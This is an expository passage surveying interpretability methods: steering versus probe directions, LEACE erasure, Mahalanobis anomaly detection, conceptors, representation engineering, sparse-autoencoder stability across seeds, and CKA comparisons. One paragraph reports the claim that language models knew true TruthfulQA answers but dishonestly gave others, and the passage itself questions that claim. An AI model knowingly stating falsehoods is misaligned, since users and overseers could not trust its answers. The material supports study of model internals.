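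Differences in the size of the shift may explain part of the gap in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that shifting the average false statement along it would give that statement the same probe score as the average true one. The vector needed is shorter for a direction at an angle to δ. At 42 degrees, it would be about three quarters as long as δ.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by fixing the side effect. They chose the strength of each push so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference,

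w ∝ (S + rI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix and r is a number that the researcher sets. A very large r gives the mean difference, and a small one moves the direction towards the probe. In the worked case, r = 1 gives (2, −0.9), which is 24 degrees from δ and has a separation of 1.6. Some such adjustment is necessary anyway, because a covariance matrix for thousands of dimensions has no inverse when it comes from fewer examples than dimensions.

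Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text to fit the directions and to test steering. The evidence that detection and steering favour different directions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any rule about exactly where the best steering direction lies.

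### Erasing a concept

A researcher may also want to remove a concept from activations, to stop a classifier from relying on gender or to find out whether a model needs a piece of information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that when every class has the same mean, and only then, no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess under any of the convex losses commonly used in training.

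One half of the proof uses the linearity of the score, which makes the average score of a class equal to the score of its mean. With a convex loss, replacing every activation by its class mean therefore cannot raise the average loss. If the class means are all equal, this replacement puts every activation at the same point, so a classifier cannot distinguish the classes.

Setting the part of each activation along δ to a constant makes the means equal, but it can destroy a lot of unrelated information. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest change that works. It first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that the variance is the same in every direction. It then removes the concept's direction and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, and with μ as the overall mean, these steps reduce to

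a′ = a − [w·(a − μ) / w·δ] δ, where w = S⁻¹δ

LEACE thus measures the concept along the probe direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the worked example, with coordinates measured from μ, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second and leaves the second unchanged. If the two classes are equally common, the average squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

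Removing the part along the probe direction would fail, because it would leave the class means 0.67 apart. This helps to explain why an older method, iterative nullspace projection, needs so many rounds of training a classifier and removing its direction. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early Google language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas iterative nullspace projection had removed 360 after 20 rounds and still left some of the information detectable by a classifier.

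Researchers can also use erasure to test what a network relies on. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the increase depended on which subspace they removed. An erasure method that ignored correlations between dimensions raised the loss to 3.24, so using that method alone would have overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech. In BERT, erasure at a single layer did the most harm at layer 11, although linear probes predicted parts of speech best at earlier layers.

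LEACE's guarantee is narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies and measured the gap between the rates at which a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell by two percentage points. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This may be because men's and women's embeddings can have equal means over all biographies but different means within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's condition, which applies to the dataset as a whole, with one that must hold within each category of the task.

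That paper also points out that a linear score can still rank examples usefully when the means are equal. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while 90% of those with it score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both averages are 0, but a score below 0 identifies 90% of the examples with the concept. Nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE does not address, can use even more information.

### Detecting unusual activations

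The mean and covariance of ordinary activations also give a way to flag strange ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation a lies from the mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction:

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μ))

With the correlated coordinates and a mean of zero, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second is larger because the coordinates usually rise together, and (1, −1) breaks that pattern. An anomaly detector based on this distance computes μ and S on ordinary inputs and flags a new activation when its distance exceeds a threshold. It needs no examples of anomalies and no list of features, but for the same reason it does not identify what is unusual about the activations it flags. It also treats the ordinary activations as one cloud, so in the triangle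 example it assigns a distance of zero to the centre, where there are no activations.

The separation of 2.3 in the probe example is the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means. The inverse covariance used in this distance can also redefine angles. Bau describes work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who assume that concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as language and gender, should have perpendicular directions. These directions often aren't perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, so Park and colleagues use a product corrected by the inverse covariance of the model's output word vectors. Bau reports good separation in their experiments but suspects gaps in the assumptions behind their proofs.

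### Conceptors

Adding δ moves every activation the same way. A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger introduced for recurrent networks in 2014, instead multiplies the activation by a matrix that it gets from the covariance:

C = S(S + tI)⁻¹

Along a principal component with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + t), where t is a positive number the researcher chooses. With t = 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The conceptor is therefore a soft projection onto a subspace.

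Conceptors also support logical operations. NOT C is I − C, and A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use both operations to steer robots. They record a robot model's activations on successful and failed attempts at a task, fit a conceptor to each set, and compute "success AND NOT failure". A direction with a factor of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure gets a combined factor of 0.82, while a direction with 0.9 for both gets 0.10. While the robot acts, they blend the combined conceptor with the identity matrix so that it does not suppress too much.

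Miao and colleagues fitted the conceptors on 15 attempts per task and tested them on 30 new ones. On ten long kitchen tasks, the model π₀.₅ succeeded 43% of the time without steering, 47% with the mean difference, and 80% with a separate conceptor for each step of computing an action. A conceptor fitted only on successful attempts reached 63%, so including the failures helped. They had stopped the model's training early to get enough failures to study, which also left more room for improvement.

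Miao and colleagues conclude that the difference between success and failure occupies several dimensions, so a single direction cannot capture it. Their comparison does not isolate the number of dimensions as the cause, because one method adds a vector and the other rescales the activation. A conceptor also omits some of the information in δ. They subtract the mean before computing the covariance, so two groups with the same covariance and different means would have identical conceptors.

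### Representation Engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned the use of such statistics into a research programme. They borrowed a distinction from neuroscience between the Sherringtonian view, which explains thought by connections between individual neurons, and the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argued that most interpretability research had followed the first view, which had worked for simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They proposed starting with high-level concepts, such as honesty, and studying how whole layers represent them.

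One of their arguments was that networks often keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This robustness counts against an account in which every connection is indispensable, but a circuit with backup routes could also survive losing a layer. The argument therefore does not by itself favour populations as the unit of analysis.

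In their basic method, they give the model pairs of inputs chosen to bring out a concept, record the activations, and apply PCA to the differences within the pairs. The first principal component becomes the "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation measures the concept. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. For functions such as honesty, they reverse the sign of every second difference. PCA normally subtracts the mean, which would remove the direction the differences share if they all pointed the same way.

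Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three LLaMA-2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average when the answers were scored by their probability. Asking the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised this to 47%. Reading vectors from three sources of examples reached between 57% and 61%. Zou and colleagues took the gap as evidence that the models often knew the truth and dishonestly gave a different answer. The scores show that the activations contain information that the usual answers don't reflect. Calling this dishonesty also assumes that the vector measures what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their own simple statements could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

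Zou and colleagues called for evidence beyond prediction, from experiments that stimulate or suppress the activity, remove it to see whether performance drops, and restore it to see whether performance recovers. They warned that a vector that works well for reading a concept may not control it. A reading vector shifts activations in the same direction for every input, so they tried computing a new vector for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts, which gave much stronger control. This took more computation, so they trained small additions to the model's weights to imitate the effect.

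The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still divides the field into reading and control, but the vectors have become simpler. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the plain mean difference underlies both contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, and the "refusal direction", which governs whether a chat model declines a request. Other work studies when such vectors fail. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for predictors of failure in the geometry of the activations.

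Some researchers now use the two directions for different purposes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model builds up the information that a probe reads, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept. It uses the raw mean difference to trace causes inside the model. It uses the covariance-corrected direction, computed within the top 200 principal components, only to measure how accurately a probe can classify.

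## Do the recovered features belong to the network or to the method?

An SAE returns a dictionary for any collection of activations, whether or not the network works with a list of features. Anyone who treats the atoms as parts of the network is therefore relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The data contain sparse recurring factors, such as languages, topics and kinds of word.
2. The network represents these factors as separate units.
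3. A sparse method recovers those units.

Any of the three can fail on its own. For example, a network might have separate units that an SAE merges or splits, or text might contain factors that the network never represents separately.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes between a weak and a strong linear representation hypothesis, much as Lee and colleagues do. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are represented linearly, and the strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views, accepts the weak hypothesis and doubts the strong one.

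He also points out that researchers often assume monosemanticity without saying so. Monosemanticity means that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If the strong claim and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough dictionary describes the entire computation. Researchers would need both to be true to show that a model is safe by listing and checking all its features. They need only the weak claim to find one worrying feature.

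Representing features as directions has a practical advantage. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* explains that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step if it is represented linearly, but not if it is represented nonlinearly. Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence that many simple features are directions. However, a commenter on his essay had tested steering vectors on a large scale and found many concepts that did not steer well, which the commenter took as weak evidence against the strong claim.

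Smith's main objection to the strong claim is that a system can know something without having a part that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this tacit representation. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but must still choose a move. If choosing required a second picture, of the rules, using that picture would require a third, and so on. At some point, the system must be built to act correctly without another picture.

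Smith uses AlphaZero, a chess program, to show that a system can compute things it does not explicitly represent. AlphaZero relies heavily on searching through possible continuations. It may choose one move because the positions that follow have a higher expected value, and no single part of the program has to contain that reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model.

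A network could also have real units that fail the monosemanticity assumption. Smith's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a precise role but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or the output. A researcher who judges features by the text that activates them would probably call a unit like this uninterpretable.

The commenter who had tested steering vectors also noted that existing techniques could not yet show whether the strong claim is false, or true but with features people cannot understand. Smith agreed that these are separate possibilities and made a testable prediction. If a network has a definite set of features, a wide enough and well-tuned SAE should converge on it. He knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models.

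### Features of the data or of the network?

Sparse recurring factors are easy to find in text, but they exist at many levels of detail. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Unless the data favour one level, they do not determine how many factors there are to recover.

Sparse data also make it harder to tell what the network contributes. Suppose a network with random weights gives each word its own random direction. An SAE could recover those directions, and each atom would have a clear label, even though the network had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) tried something similar by training SAEs on randomly initialised transformers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting features still received plausible automatic interpretations.

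A plausible label is weak evidence that a network has learned a feature. The evidence can be stronger if the trained network yields features that a random network doesn't. Bricken and colleagues found such a difference in their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, they still recovered many single-token features, but few others that made sense.

Agreement between different networks is also hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues found that SAE features span similar spaces across language models (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). This could mean that networks tend to arrive at the same features, but models might also agree because they were trained on similar text. The finding also compares only the spaces, and two networks could share a space without having any features in common.

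### Training the same SAE again

A more direct test of the method is to train an SAE twice on the same network, changing only the seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. If the network's features determine the result, the two dictionaries should match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, training two SAEs of 32,768 atoms each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

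The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder's detectors and once for the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions, so it is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

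Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in each of the nine appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more of the SAEs tended to have better automated descriptions, but some that appeared in only one also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but the feature's partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run would find.

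How much SAEs agree depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Since these choices change the recovered features while the network stays the same, the features depend on the method as well as the network. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations rather than a universal list of features.

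Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE features across adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which could explain much of the agreement between layers.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and a different seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. Such a match is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, because the typical cosine between two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is about 0.04.

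The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never, and the first group was larger. These figures suggest more stability than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and came from a different part of a different model, and features only had to match in the decoder.

Stable features also mattered more to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both. Many unstable features respond to spelling rather than meaning, judging by their descriptions, which mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for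 stable features.

Two dictionaries can disagree on every atom and still describe the same region of activation space. Suppose one has three atoms along the coordinate axes, and another has these three:

- (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The atoms within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between atoms from different sets is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 gives no matches. If each dictionary also includes the opposite directions, both can rebuild any activation in the space. If the activations form a round cloud, they are equally sparse in both dictionaries and the training loss doesn't favour either one, so the seed determines which one the SAE learns.

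Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. The unstable atoms in each SAE had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. The leading directions of the unstable atoms in one SAE also captured the unstable atoms in another SAE well. This overlap is not very surprising, because even a random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. They got stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable atoms by their directions. It worked almost as well on an SAE with a different seed, so unstable atoms do occupy a similar region each time.

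For this part of the activations, a subspace is a more reproducible description than a list of features. Other researchers have offered a related explanation, that a concept with several dimensions can be described equally well by many different sets of atoms.

Training on more data makes dictionaries more similar, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to this similarity. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features matched the reference at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million, though by then the reconstruction quality was already very close to the reference's. In two of the three matched pairs they show, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs shared a starting point, in which case independently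 trained ones might agree even less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries will eventually agree under four conditions. One is that only one set of features, ignoring order, minimises the training loss. The three-dimensional example does not meet this condition, so no amount of data would make its two dictionaries agree.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. A feature that reappears across seeds is less likely to be an accident of the starting weights. But an error that lowers the training loss could also appear in every run, and SAEs are prone to at least one such error.

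### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Training a larger dictionary on the same activations changes some of the old features as well as adding new ones. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work on feature splitting, in which several more specific features replaced a single general one. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied, the general feature remains but stops activating on cases that a specific feature covers. For example, if a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", the first may fail to activate on "lion".

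The penalty for active atoms can cause absorption even if the network represents both "starts with L" and "lion". Suppose it represents them with perpendicular unit vectors s and t, and that the activation is s for most L words and s + t for "lion". A dictionary containing s and t needs two atoms for "lion", with a total strength of 2. A dictionary containing s and (s + t)/√2 needs only one, with a strength of √2 (about 1.4). Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty.

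A one-pass encoder can produce this result easily. If the detector for the general feature is s − t, it outputs 1 on other L words and 0 on "lion". Training therefore favors a dictionary whose "starts with L" feature has an exception that the network lacks. Clamping that feature to zero would not remove the information about the first letter of "lion".

More data would not remove this incentive. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not systematically reduce absorption, and some of their SAEs trained on less data did better than the reference on absorption.

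Smith describes a similar problem with compositional codes. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six atoms are enough to describe them, with two active for each object. But an SAE with a large dictionary can instead learn nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, and use only one per object. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate atom for every activation in the training data would be perfectly sparse and accurate, but would not explain how the network combines colour and shape.

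In 2025, Leask and colleagues argued that SAE features are not canonical units, that is, not a uniquely correct set of parts. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, two of the reasons are that features change with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. Paulo and Belrose mention a third result, that a "meta-SAE" trained on the atoms of another SAE can break them down into more specific features.

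These findings suggest that no single dictionary contains the network's basic parts. They don't rule out the existence of such parts, because the absorption example has a correct answer that the SAE fails to recover.

### A test with known features

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. This makes the first two premises true by construction, so any failure must come from the SAE.

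They tested four SAE designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a whole batch of activations. Matryoshka requires smaller groups of atoms nested inside the dictionary, as well as the full dictionary, to reconstruct the activation. Each SAE had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones, both exactly matching the data. All features were equally common in one version of the test, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000.

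When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

When feature frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

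Recovery rates are low partly because the features were used unevenly. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, while the less common half account for under 1%. An SAE that recovers only the common features can therefore explain much of the variance. Such an SAE may be good enough for reconstruction, but a researcher using it to look for a rare and dangerous feature would probably miss it.

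The test was also demanding because it had only 100 dimensions. The compressed-sensing formula K × log(N/K) gives about 101, before the constant factor, for finding 20 active features among 3,200. GPT-2 Small has about three times as many dimensions as the formula gives for its SAE. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the features were recoverable in that case, but the failure rates may not apply to networks with more dimensions relative to the formula's result.

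Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. At 20 active atoms, the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest atom averaged 0.64 for TopK, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. In this test, the designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on feature recovery. Reconstruction can thus help to compare SAEs even when a good score does not show that the features are correct.

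### Freezing parts of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE still scores well if training cannot change some of its parts. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The atoms are random directions that never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The atoms start as random directions and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
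- **Frozen encoder:** The detectors are random, but their thresholds and the atoms can still change.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 atoms and 500 million training tokens. The probing test measured how well the single most relevant atom could detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The editing test replaced the strengths of some atoms on a word such as "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

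The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active atoms.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These two baseline scores come from different versions, since the frozen decoder did best at probing but poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. They also report interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, but that test contrasted activating passages with random ones, so even vague descriptions could score well.

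The fully frozen decoder also did much worse at reconstruction. With JumpReLU, it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. Its editing score of 0.55 is also low, since an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 for leaving every other fact unchanged.

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training overall, but it is also the least random. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction still allows an atom to turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts at d can end at 0.8d + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to d. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random atom typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, but it can raise this to about 0.6 by turning towards the feature. If four such atoms are active together at equal strength, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.83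 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen atom can point exactly at an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but atoms can carry a lot of information about a feature without pointing exactly at it.

In an additional test, they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, or 18 degrees, and the SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. A frozen decoder with atoms drawn in the same way explained 43% and scored 0.56. Letting atoms turn by up to 18 degrees thus closed more than half of the gap to full training on both measures. Probing did not improve, so the extra learning did not help single atoms detect concepts.

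The other two versions are also only partly random. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when an atom activates, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is trained freely in both decoder baselines. The frozen decoder in the table also benefits from an aggregate statistic, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions using the covariance of real activations. It explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% when they drew the directions uniformly.

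Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. There were only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions are equally good.

At two of the three sites, the editing test barely distinguished good SAEs from useless ones. On Llama, one frozen SAE collapsed, explaining none of the variance and detecting concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained version. This result supports the complaint about current metrics more clearly than the close scores on Gemma do.

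The experiments may also help explain why dictionaries depend on the seed. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, although most atoms had barely moved from their random starting points. If this is common, much of the reconstruction comes from learning to use whatever directions the seed supplied. Korznikov and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement between seeds increases with longer training.

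They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs in general. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. Clearly beating the frozen versions would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone.

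## What can aggregate statistics hide or distort?

Very different sets of activations can have the same mean and covariance, and a few large signals can dominate these statistics. However, aggregate statistics don't depend on a random seed, so anyone who computes them from the same activations gets the same numbers.

### What the covariance leaves open

Suppose each activation, measured from the mean, is a = Dz. The columns of D are the atoms, and the strengths in z are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance is then

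S = DDᵀ

Now take any rotation Q of the list of strengths, so that QQᵀ = I. The atoms of the dictionary DQ are mixtures of the old ones, but its covariance is the same:

(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

The new dictionary, DQ, also reconstructs the same activations, using the strengths Qᵀz, which are again uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance therefore cannot be used to choose between D and DQ.

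In the earlier triangle example, the strengths are correlated, because only one feature is on at a time. But the three atoms sum to zero, so the correlations cancel and the covariance is ⅓DDᵀ, which is ½ in every direction. Some choices of Q turn the triangle. Others replace its three atoms with two perpendicular ones and a third of length zero, so the covariance doesn't even reveal how many features there are. Two data sets with no triangle in them also have the same mean and covariance:

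- a Gaussian cloud with variance ½ in every direction
- points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1

Telling the triangle, the cloud and the circle apart takes higher-order statistics, such as the average cube of the measurements along a direction. For the triangle, this average is ¼cos 3θ, where θ is the angle between the direction and u₁, and it peaks only along the three feature directions. For the cloud and the circle, it is zero in every direction. The average fourth power distinguishes these two shapes, since it is ¾ for the cloud and ⅜ for the circle.

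Sparsity also uses information that the covariance lacks. Each activation in the triangle data needs one atom at strength 1 with the correct dictionary, but two atoms at strength 1 if the dictionary is rotated by 60 degrees, so a sparse method selects the original. For the Gaussian cloud, no statistic can identify the original atoms, because uncorrelated Gaussian strengths remain independent after any rotation. On the circle, every rotation of the triangular dictionary is equally sparse on average, so the angle of an SAE's dictionary would depend on the random seed.

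### Comparing two networks

Researchers often want to know whether two networks represent inputs in similar ways. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, and nothing indicates which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, avoids matching neurons by comparing inputs within each network. The researcher gives both networks the same n inputs and, for each network, makes an n × n table of the distance between its activations for each pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two tables.

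Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is now a common alternative in machine learning. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. In the form used in *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Apart from a factor of n, XᵀX and YᵀY are the networks' covariance matrices, and YᵀX records how each dimension of one network varies with each dimension of the other. The same score comes from comparing the tables of dot products between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which makes CKA a close relative of RSA. It runs from 0 to 1.

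Rotating one network's activations changes X to XQ but leaves the table of inner products the same, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Distances don't change either. RSA and CKA can therefore compare networks without matching their neurons, but for the same reason they can't identify individual features. A network with one neuron per feature gets a perfect score when compared with a rotated copy in which every neuron mixes all the features.

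A score could also ignore all invertible linear transformations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such scores are meaningless when activations have more dimensions than there are data points. A linear transformation can then generally turn one set of activations into any other, so every comparison gives the same result. They proposed CKA because it ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scale.

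### Do individual coordinates matter after all?

Ignoring rotations loses nothing important if a network's coordinates are arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues argued for the residual stream. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, questioned whether coordinates are arbitrary in brains and networks. According to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, that study found that vision and hearing networks, and sensory areas of the brain, match one another better in their own coordinates than after random rotations.

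De Varda and colleagues ran the same test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They used some of 627 sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. The average was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also lowered the average correlation in brain scans of people reading the sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

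A rotation learned to maximise the match still matched other models, and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical, much better than the model's own coordinates did. De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical". Their results support looking for features in directions other than single coordinates, but RSA and CKA discard some real agreement between networks.

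Elhage and colleagues show that a network could do the same computation in other coordinates, but training may still favor some coordinates over others. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models through training and found that the advantage of the models' own coordinates rose from 0.003, which was not clearly different from zero, to 0.014. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that hard tasks have so few good solutions that networks converge even in their single units. De Varda and colleagues point out that this theory relies on a nonlinear function acting on each unit separately, which the residual stream lacks.

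### Shared features in different arrangements

Superposition can make networks with the same features look different. For example, two networks might each store four features in two dimensions as opposite pairs, like those of Elhage and colleagues. One pairs feature 1 with 2 and feature 3 with 4, while the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. A ReLU decoder can recover any single feature from either network.

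If each of the four inputs contains a different feature at strength 1, the CKA between the networks is only 0.5. RSA compares the distances between activations, which are 2 for paired features and √2 for all others. Because the two networks pair the features differently, the correlation between their distance tables is −0.5. CKA rises to 1 if we first replace the activations with correct lists of the four feature strengths.

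*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies this effect in scores that match individual neurons. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature, while each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best match has a correlation of only 1/√n. For three features, that is 0.58, even though both networks contain the same information.

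Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the seed within each pair. The networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. They then trained an SAE on each network and matched the strengths of the SAE atoms instead of the neurons' activations. The matching scores rose sharply for 16 and 32 neurons but fell for 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had kept few of the same features.

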